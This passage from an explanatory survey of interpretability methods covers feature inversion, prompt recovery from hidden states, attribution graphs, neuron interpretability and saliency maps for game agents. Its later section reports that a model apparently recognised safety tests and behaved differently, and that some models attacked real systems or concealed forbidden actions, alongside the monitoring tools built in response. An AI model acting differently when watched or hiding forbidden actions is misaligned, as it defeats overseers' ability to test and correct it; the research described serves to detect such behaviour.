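One experiment makes this explanation unlikely for AlexNet. The researchers recoloured a picture of a red apple green and then blue, and the decoder recovered each colour from the final scores. Few training photographs can have shown a blue apple, so the blue almost certainly came from the scores. The reconstructions alone show only that the colour was still there, but AlexNet's label also changed with the colour, from "pomegranate" to "Granny Smith apple" to "croquet ball", which shows that it relied on colour for this picture.

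They then set the five highest scores to zero and had the decoder reconstruct the apple from the other 995. The picture depended much more on these small scores than on the top five, which determined the label.

### Images that match for the network but not for people

In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, a difference between two inputs that disappears at one layer cannot return later. The set of inputs that produce the same activity as a given photograph can therefore only stay the same or grow with depth. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked whether people would recognise the inputs in this set. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to an observer. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same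 network activity as a natural image or sound.

The researchers made metamers by starting from noise and adjusting it to match the network activity produced by the original input. They deliberately left out penalties for implausible images, because these can make a match look natural and hide how different other matches are. They accepted a metamer only if the network assigned it to the same class as the original and the activity it produced matched the original's far better than the activity of random pairs of training examples matched each other.

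Participants then sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from the early stages of five standard image classifiers, but their accuracy fell with depth and came close to chance at the last stages, where many images looked like noise. The networks classified the same images as accurately as the original photographs. Feather and colleagues found the same pattern in five networks trained on larger datasets, four trained without labels, and two speech recognition networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

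Adding a smoothness penalty made metamers easier for people to recognise, and training a network to resist adversarial changes helped more. Even so, metamers from late stages never became as recognisable as natural images. Other networks usually failed to recognise them too, and mostly failed on the same ones as people did. This suggests that much of the information a network discards is specific to that network, and that the task doesn't require discarding it.

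The search matches activity only approximately and may favour some kinds of metamer over others, so these images may not be typical matches. They still show that both recognisable reconstructions and noise can match a late layer's activity. Much of the difference between the two comes from the penalty or the decoder.

### A network that keeps everything and ignores most of it

A classifier can ignore information that its layers have kept, though metamers could give the impression that it ignores only what a layer has destroyed. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier in which every step is exactly reversible, so it loses no information. Its last layer has as many numbers as the image. For ImageNet photographs, the classifier uses 1,000 of these numbers as class scores and ignores the rest. It got 29.5% of the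 test images wrong, close to the 28.7% for VGG-19, a standard classifier.

Because the network is reversible, the researchers could combine the 1,000 scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another and compute the corresponding image. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first. Using a search, they found approximately the same effect in an ordinary network, ResNet-152.

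A new classifier trained only on the numbers the original ignored did better than the original. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that the original ignored these numbers because cross-entropy, the usual training objective, rewards scores that predict the label but does not encourage the use of every feature that could help.

Researchers trained a reversible network on pictures of handwritten digits, adding to each picture a single pixel whose position gave away the digit. The network made no mistakes when the pixel was there, but got 57.1% of the digits wrong when it was missing. The shape of every digit was still fully recoverable from the last layer, but the class scores depended heavily on that one pixel. The researchers then changed the training so that the last-layer numbers not used as class scores would contain as little information about the class as possible, which reduced the error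 without the pixel to 34.7%.

### Recovering a prompt from a language model

The design of an ordinary transformer does not guarantee that it is reversible. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that its normalisation and attention layers, among others, can give the same result for different inputs. This is compatible with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states, because a prompt can take only certain values. The small network can give every input on a half-line the same hidden values. But if the only inputs allowed were (2, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 3), we could always tell which one had occurred, because their hidden values, (3, 3), (2, 4) and (4, 0), are all different.

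The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right. It assumes a finite set of prompts, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and components that are all real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The proof treats the squared distance between the final states of two different prompts as a function of the weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.

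One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that the distance isn't zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can pass that token's numbers through to the end. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. Since the number of prompts is finite, this holds for all pairs at once. A gradient descent step may stretch or bend the space of weights, but it almost never flattens a region with volume into one without, so the probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of steps.

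Two different prompts can still produce the same state if someone deliberately sets up the network that way, for example by giving two tokens identical starting numbers. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between states, which matters because computers round numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted any pair less than 0.000001 apart as a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

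von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, also found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding their activity to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a small number. The hardest pairs to tell apart also became less well separated as prompts grew longer. von Strauss describes the guarantee as an idealisation, because the proof leaves out common training practices such as clipping gradients and calculating in low precision.

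SipIt, the recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, tests each vocabulary item at most once at each position, and it uses gradients to try likely candidates first. It returns the prompt itself, unlike methods that translate internal activity into a description. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. SipIt also recovered every prompt from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

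SipIt requires the states at every position. The final state alone identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which uses gradients to recover text from a model's last layer, also attributes the difficulty to computation, since only one text is correct for each record. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) reports that a trained inverter recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly. It recovered none after Bell added noise to the states, with more noise on the units that mattered less to the prediction.

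### Recoverable information need not be used

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find information about the prompt, that information is still present in the network's internal activity. By the same reasoning, finding the information with a probe is no evidence that the model used it.

In the small network, an inversion method can recover x2 exactly from the hidden values (3, 3) by computing (2·h1 − h2) / 3, even though small changes in x2 leave the output at 6. The method may combine the hidden values in any way that helps to recover the input, but the rest of the network uses only their sum, h1 + h2, in which small changes in x2 cancel.

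However, inversion can help show what the output doesn't depend on. If two inputs produce identical activity throughout a layer, and no connection bypasses that layer, the output can't depend on the difference between them. This requires showing that the activity is identical. A blurry reconstruction isn't enough, because the layer may hold details that the reconstruction lacks, such as the colours that Mahendran and Vedaldi's search missed.

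It is also hard to tell which part of the internal state a prediction uses. Bell used gradients to identify the 128 directions in a middle layer's activity to which the next-token prediction was most sensitive. Removing them from Mistral-7B changed the predicted probabilities very little, with a divergence of 0.06 nats. Keeping only those directions caused a divergence of 5 to 10 nats in Mistral-7B and two larger models. GPT-2 models showed the opposite pattern. Gradients measure the effect of small changes, but removing a direction can be a large change, so the two tests need not agree. Bell also warns that the directions chosen for the large models were unstable because they came from only 200 examples.

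### Following one input's own path back

A search that starts from noise uses gradients computed at images other than the one it is meant to explain. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, proposes to go back along the path that the original input took. Since many inputs can match a given state, Shu argues, the state alone does not determine which one to return, and the missing information lies in the forward pass that produced it. The method works as follows:

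1. Run the input forward and keep the activity and local gradients at each stage.
2. Select a feature, such as some channels of one layer, and set the rest of that layer to zero.
3. Send the selected activity back one stage by ordinary backpropagation.
4. Multiply the result by a matrix that turns it into an estimate of the activity at that earlier stage.
5. Use the local gradients to predict what this estimate would produce one stage later, compare the prediction with the state already estimated there, and correct the estimate with a second matrix.
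6. Repeat from step 3 until the estimate reaches the input.

The small network shows why backpropagation needs a correction. For the input (2, 1), sending the hidden values (3, 3) back through the weights gives 1·3 + 2·3 = 9 for x1 and 1·3 − 1·3 = 0 for x2. Multiplying (9, 0) by the matrix with rows (2/9, 1/9) and (1/9, 5/9) recovers (2, 1). In a large network, the right matrix differs from input to input. Shu estimates matrices shared across inputs by regression, typically on 4,096 examples, and relies on step 5 to reduce the remaining error.

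Shu compared this method with a search that started from noise, using ResNet18 and 16 photographs. The search reproduced the target activity well, with a cosine similarity of 0.958 (1 means the same direction), but its pictures had a similarity of only 0.035 to the photographs. Shu's method produced pictures with a similarity of 0.939 to the photographs and took 0.14 seconds per picture instead of 24. Shu cautions that the comparison isn't like-for-like, because the new method has access to the photograph's own forward pass.

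With that access, the method might produce a picture that just shows the photograph rather than the selected feature. To test this, Shu combined the target activity of one photograph with the local gradients of another. In ResNet18, the result had a similarity of 0.939 to the photograph that supplied the gradients and 0.034 to the one that supplied the activity. Shu takes this to confirm that the path is part of what the method inverts. It also means that, for a whole layer of this network, the picture reveals very little about the activity it is supposed to explain. The pattern of active units can produce an image by itself, as it did in guided backpropagation.

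Other controls show that the selected feature does have some influence. Different channels produced different pictures, with an average similarity of 0.497 in ResNet18 and 0.099 in the transformer Swin-T. The selected activity also had more influence in another transformer, ViT-B/32, than in ResNet18. When Shu set the target activity to zero, the picture was blank, but the method guarantees this because it only multiplies the activity and never adds a constant.

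To test whether the features mattered to a decision, Shu ranked channels in three bird classifiers by gradient times activation and replaced the highest-ranked ones with their average values. This reduced the winning class's lead more than replacing random channels did, in all 48 combinations of model, layer and group size. In GPT-2, ablating the 32 highest-ranked channels reduced the top token's lead by 0.567 on average, while ablating random groups had almost no effect. These results support the ranking, but they would have been the same whatever the pictures looked like, because Shu computed the ranking without them.

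Shu makes the same distinction, writing that "an inverse is not itself a causal intervention". The clearest example is ViT-B/32, which divides a photograph into 49 patches and keeps a separate token for classification. At the last stage tested, Shu's method still produced a picture for each patch, but setting any of those patch states to zero had no effect on the decision, because from that point on the classifier uses only the separate token.

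## Tracing a decision through features inside the network

Suppose a heat map for a photograph of a bird highlights the breast. The map shows where the evidence was, but it would look the same whether the network had responded to the colour there, a pattern of spots or the curve of the outline. Feature visualisation suggests what a unit responds to in general, but not whether the unit mattered for this bird. Tracing a decision through internal features is an attempt to find out which features mattered for a single input and what they respond to.

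### Splitting a heat map by internal feature

In 2023, Achtibat and colleagues published Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which adds a filter to LRP. The backward pass starts from the class score, as in LRP. At a chosen layer, the program keeps the relevance of one channel (a single unit or feature map), sets the relevance of all the others to zero, and continues to the pixels. This produces a heat map of that channel's share of the decision. Doing this for the most relevant channels splits the original map into several, one for each channel.

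For the small network at (2, 1), the basic LRP rule gives (6, 0). Keeping only h1 gives (2, 1), and keeping only h2 gives (4, −1). The two maps add up to the original, but only the separate maps show that x2 supports h1 and counts equally against h2.

Researchers usually work out what a channel represents by collecting the photographs that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the photographs in which the channel received the most relevance, because a channel can respond strongly to something that has little effect on the class score. They crop these photographs to the part that the channel's map highlights. A user can then compare the highlighted region of a new photograph with these crops and decide that the channel detects, say, spotted plumage.

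That last step is still a human guess, with the same risks as guessing a unit's role from any set of examples. The maps also have the same faults as the LRP rules that produce them. With the positive-only rule, for instance, the convergence that Sixt and colleagues proved should make different channels' maps more alike the further those channels are from the pixels. A channel's relevance is also only a share of a score, so it doesn't establish what would happen without the channel.

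### Estimating the effect of a replacement

The direct test is to change the channel and rerun the rest of the network. In language models, researchers often take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the name of a country, and record the internal activity for both. They then copy one piece of activity from the first run into the second. If the second answer becomes closer to the first, the copied activity carried information that the model used. This procedure, called activation patching, needs a new forward pass for each piece tested, and a large model has millions of pieces.

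Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all these effects at once:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activity in the run we want to change, a′ is the activity we would copy in, and m is the output we measure, such as the score of one answer minus the score of another. We get the activities from two forward passes and the gradients from one backward pass. The formula applies the gradient-times-input method inside the network, with one of the runs as the baseline.

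Suppose we change the run on (1, 3) by copying values from the run on (2, 1). Their hidden values are (4, 0) and (3, 3). Copying h2 replaces 0 with 3 and raises the output by 3, from 4 to 7. The estimated rise is also 3, because the output is the sum of the hidden units. If we instead make the replacement one step earlier, on the total that enters h2 before the ReLU, that total goes from −1 to 3 and the output again rises by 3. But the unit is off in the run we are changing, so its gradient is zero and so is the estimate. A researcher who used the estimates to decide where to look would skip this unit.

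The softmax in an attention layer can cause the same failure. When a token gives nearly all its attention to one other token, a tiny change in the query has almost no effect, although replacing the query might redirect the attention completely. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this problem in *AtP\** (2024), and they address it by recomputing the attention weights instead of approximating them. They also described a second problem. If a component raises the output by one route and lowers it by another, the two effects nearly cancel, and a small error in estimating either can make an important component look irrelevant. To address this, they run extra backward passes, each with the signal through one layer blocked, so that the two effects don't always cancel.

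Another remedy is to average the gradient between the old activity and the new one, as Integrated Gradients does for inputs. As the total entering h2 goes from −1 to 3, it is positive for three quarters of the distance, so the average gradient is ¾. Multiplying this by the change of 4 gives the correct answer, 3. Averaging takes several more passes through the network, so many researchers use the quick estimate to draw up a shortlist and then make the actual replacements.

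### The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Any tracing method needs a definition of an internal feature. The obvious candidates are the network's hidden units, which this literature calls neurons. In a transformer, the neurons are in the MLP blocks, ordinary layers of units that alternate with the attention layers and process each token separately.

Many neurons didn't seem to have a single meaning, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Tracing a decision back to a neuron like this doesn't explain much, because the neuron could be responding to either a cat or a car.

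The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. Two units can hold three features, for example, if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0),  B = (−0.5, 0.87),  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, we multiply each unit's activity by its entry in that feature's direction, add the products and apply a ReLU. When only A is present, the reading for A is 1 and the other two are 0. When A and B are both present, they interfere, and the reading for each is 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. It also makes single units hard to interpret, since the second unit's value is positive for B and negative for C, and B and C may be unrelated.

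A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It is a second network, trained on the activity a of one layer, and it computes

z = ReLU(W_e·a + b_e),  â = W_d·z + b_d

where z usually has far more entries than a. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ·Σz_i, so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activity while using as few features as possible. In the example above, a good one would have three features and would turn the activity (1, 0) into "A and nothing else".

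*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, dates the use of sparse autoencoders on models with billions of weights to mid-2024. The known failures it lists include features that never respond, duplicate features, and features that change when training is repeated with another random seed. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also do well on the usual summary scores. As with guided backpropagation, a result that looks meaningful may therefore depend little on what the network learned.

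### Attribution graphs

In 2025 two companion papers from Anthropic used sparse features to trace whole decisions. Ameisen and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what the MLP blocks will output. Each of its features reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model.
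2. Run a prompt through the original model. In the replacement model, fix the attention weights and the LayerNorm spreads at the values from this run, and add an error node wherever the features fail to rebuild an MLP output. On this prompt, the replacement model now gives exactly the original output.
3. Start from the score of the predicted word and work backwards. With the attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes, so each contribution can become an arrow in a graph.
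4. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes with the most influence on the answer. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained.
5. Group and label related features by inspecting the texts that activate them.
6. Change these features in the original model to test what the graph predicts.

An arrow's weight is the activity of the earlier feature times its effect on the next feature's input. In the small network at (2, 1), the arrows from x1 and x2 into h1 would have weights of 2 and 1, and those into h2 would have weights of 4 and −1. CRP gave the same numbers, because both methods split sums in proportion to the contributions.

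One published example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for capitals to activate features that promote the word "Austin". A weaker path connects the Dallas features directly to "Austin". A heat map over the prompt might have highlighted "Dallas" and "capital", but it couldn't have shown Texas, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

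Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features, which made "Austin" less likely. When they replaced these features with the California features recorded from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Because the swap changed the original model rather than the replacement model that the graph describes, it is good evidence that the original model relied on an internal representation of the state.

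Lindsey and colleagues said, however, that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and still left a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%. For a smaller research model, the replacement model without error nodes chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. Error nodes make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph, like CP-LRP, shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it.

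### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026 Cammarata, who helped establish the standard examples of polysemantic neurons, argued that researchers had misread those examples. If that is right, researchers could trace decisions through the network's own units, without a second model or reconstruction error.

The news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports Cammarata's new interpretation that the famous neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. This can be tested by checking whether the neuron also responds to that shape on other objects.

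Supporters of superposition had also relied on a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons that later neurons could read. Cammarata, one of the circuit's discoverers, now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

More systematic evidence comes from retraining the same image model, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data but added newer design features meant to help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, the smaller networks had coarser concepts rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where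 a larger one had several. This makes it harder to explain InceptionV1's unclear neurons by superposition, because a shortage of neurons should have caused the most mixing in the small versions. The original model's deep layers are still hard to interpret, and Cammarata reports that the old design still produces messy ones.

For language models, the essay gives preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The audits count each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles":

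| Poles in Qwen3-32B | Share |
|---|---|
| one main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| two related jobs | about 7% |
| not yet understood | about 2–4% |

By contrast, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023. The models, tools and standards have changed since then, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Cammarata also says the result depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job. For instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether an observer counts that as one job or three depends on knowing the history.

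Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions could predict its behaviour. A judge model using the descriptions was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. That test is fairly easy, since random text seldom touches on a neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They acknowledge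 that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The sparsity result may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Following a decision neuron by neuron therefore means examining more neurons in a larger model, even if every neuron is clear.

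Some of a neuron's triggers seem unrelated but make more sense when we look at what the neuron does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds both to a prompt about password cracking and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron promoted two unrelated concepts at the same time. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to the fact.

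Critics mostly objected to the larger conclusion. According to the same news summary, which draws on MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and wrote that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

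Potts's "hunch" criticism was stronger in October, before the November papers tested predictions and switched neurons off. Hilton's objection is harder to answer, because a model could still be mostly unexplained even if 90% of its poles have a clear function. In the small network, we can describe both hidden units perfectly, as the positive parts of x1 + x2 and 2·x1 − x2, but neither description shows that x2 has no effect near (2, 1). We see that only when we add the two units together, and a large model adds together thousands of units.

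### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach leaves the units aside and asks a language model to describe the activity as a whole. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic in May, consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives the activity a from inside a target model and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activity. The score is

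similarity(a, reconstructor(verbaliser(a)))

and reinforcement learning adjusts both models to raise it. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions. In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the company says that the early descriptions were uninformative and the rebuilt activity was far off, and that both improved with training. It uses the method in safety tests before releasing a model, to look for things that the model represents but doesn't write down.

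Reconstruction is a useful check because a description that fits any activity equally well would score badly, but a high score does not guarantee a good explanation. Because the text up to a given token determines the activity there, a verbaliser could repeat that text, and a reconstructor could recover the activity exactly by running a copy of the target model on it. Since the two models train together, they might also come to use a phrase in a sense other than its ordinary one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore evaluate the descriptions separately, and report that the descriptions became more informative during training even though only reconstruction was rewarded.

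An accurate description of a model's internal activity may include features that didn't affect its answer. To test whether part of a description did, a researcher could edit that part, have the reconstructor turn the new text into activity, put that activity back into the model and see whether the answer changes.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs less compute and uses gradients to turn activity into words. It measures how a small change at a middle layer affects later parts of the model, averages these rates over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to read which concepts the layer represents. As with SmoothGrad, the average may not be correct for any single input. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduce the noise by grouping similar activity, averaging within each group, and giving little weight to groups that produce poor readings. They also use LRP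 in the backward pass. Their version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but it still applies one fixed map per layer to every input.

### Giving up on a complete account

Attribution graphs were meant to break a model into parts and explain how all the parts interact, which these tools don't do. Two of the largest groups in the field have now moved away from that goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions they could measure.

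Nanda explained the change with two cases in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the next day. In one, Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model could tell that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its internal activity on prompts such as "you're in a test" and on prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference seemed to stop the model from treating the situation as a test, so the tests could work again without anyone needing a detailed account of the mechanism.

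The other case was the team's own year of work on sparse autoencoders. They spent months trying to improve reconstruction scores, and Nanda said they learned little from it. They made more progress once they asked what the autoencoders were good for. The features were "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected explanations when researchers didn't know why a model behaved as it did, but simpler tools such as linear probes did better when researchers already knew which concept to detect or change. Heat maps and feature visualisations had also uncovered things no one was looking for, such as source tags and dumbbells with arms.

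In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap put the neurons that Cammarata defends to the same kind of practical test. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they promote, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

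In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had produced the attribution graphs, had changed its priorities. The team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms and now favours work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. It had found a complete account difficult to produce, whereas translating activity into text was proving tractable.

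Lindsey also gives reasons that concern the models themselves. They increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what those models were responding to. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it uses on tools that turn activity into text, although the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

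## Finding the features that drive an agent's actions

An agent, such as a program that plays a video game, repeatedly chooses actions that affect what it observes next, whereas an image classifier just labels each photograph it is given. Such agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes actions more likely if they led to rewards, such as points. An agent's policy is the function that turns each observation into an action, or into a probability for every possible action.

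### What changes when the output is an action

Many of these networks produce two outputs from the same hidden layers. The policy, also known as the actor, gives each action a raw score, or logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The critic estimates the value of the current situation, meaning the reward that the agent can still expect:

V = average of (r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the future rewards, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training uses the value to improve the policy, but the agent uses only the policy to choose its actions.

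The two outputs can rely on different features. Suppose that in the small network, the value is h1 + h2 and the lead of "right" over "left" is h1 − h2. At (2, 1), the gradient is (3, 0) for the value and (−1, 2) for the lead. A heat map of the value would leave x2 blank, although x2 affects the agent's direction more than x1 does.

An agent may also act for reasons outside its current observation. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an agent that has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. It may turn right because it picked up a blue key several moves ago, or because the blue lock is several moves ahead. If it crosses dangerous ice on the way, it may be putting speed before safety. Gajcin and Dusparic object that heat maps explain an action only by the current state and leave out plans, goals and outside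 events.

A network with a memory carries a set of numbers from one step to the next, so some of the past is available inside it. Other effects of the past pass through the game environment, where backpropagation normally can't follow them. An unfinished draft, *Saliency as causality*, proposes training a second network to imitate the environment, so that gradients can run back through time in both the environment and the agent.

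### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of game-playing agents hard to interpret. They measured instead how much the outputs change when one part of the screen becomes blurred. For a screen I and a position on it, the altered screen is

I′ = I·(1 − M) + B·M

where B is a blurred copy of the whole screen and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen position and fades around it. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The saliency of that position for the policy is

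S = ½ · Σ_a (ℓ_a(I) − ℓ_a(I′))²

where ℓ_a is the logit of action a. The formula for the critic is the same, with the value in place of the logits. Greydanus and colleagues computed a score at every fifth pixel in each direction, which comes to 256 altered copies of an 80 by 80 screen.

Suppose blurring the ball changes the logits of two actions from 2 and 1 to 1 and 3. The saliency is ½·(1 + 4) = 2.5, and the agent now prefers the other action. If the blur instead raises both logits by 3, the saliency is 9, but the probabilities don't change, because a softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A bright region may therefore have no effect on the choice. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a later method, SARFA, which gives a high score only to changes that affect the action being explained more than the others.

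Greydanus and colleagues planted a shortcut to check that the maps could expose it. They trained agents to predict the moves of a strong expert agent, and added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. The brightness of these pixels revealed the expert's move, except for control agents, which got random values. All the agents reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested, because the agents with useful hints depended on the hint pixels.

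They then showed 31 students videos of both kinds of agent playing Breakout. Without heat maps, 35.5% of the students said the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 48.4% chose the agent that relied on hints. With heat maps, the figures were 58.1% and 25.8%. This is good evidence that the method can find a strong shortcut in a known place, and that people without training can use the heat maps.

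In the same paper, Greydanus and colleagues interpreted maps of agents whose strategies nobody knew in advance. A Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. Just before this shot, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. The researchers inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

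The researchers did not test this by changing the opponent or the path of the ball. The blur affected only the current frame, and these agents had a memory, so they could have inferred the ball's position from earlier frames. In a preliminary test of memory, the researchers shrank the stored numbers by 1%. The Pong and Breakout policies reacted most just before the ball met the paddle, but the researchers acknowledge that a policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

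The maps were more useful for suggesting what to check. Several weak Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track the corridors but not the ghosts, so the researchers looked at the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

### How many explanations had been tested

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers for claims about agents that cited heat maps as evidence. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers:

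| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explained behaviour | Claims tested by experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| blurring parts of the screen | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| hiding whole objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| attention layers in the network | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Eight of the claims, including the account of the Pong agent, came from Greydanus and colleagues, and none of these was tested. The three tested claims held up. For example, maps had suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions. When its researchers put an extra pellet beside a path it had taken in training, the agent left the pellet and repeated its old moves.

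Some of the other claims were hard to test. One was that an agent in the game Seaquest had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues couldn't see what observation would disprove it. They recommend that researchers state which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow.

They then tested three explanations of this form using Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state. When they move an enemy this way, the game still produces an ordinary screen. Blurring a patch of the screen produces an image that the game would never show, so the network's response to it may mean little.

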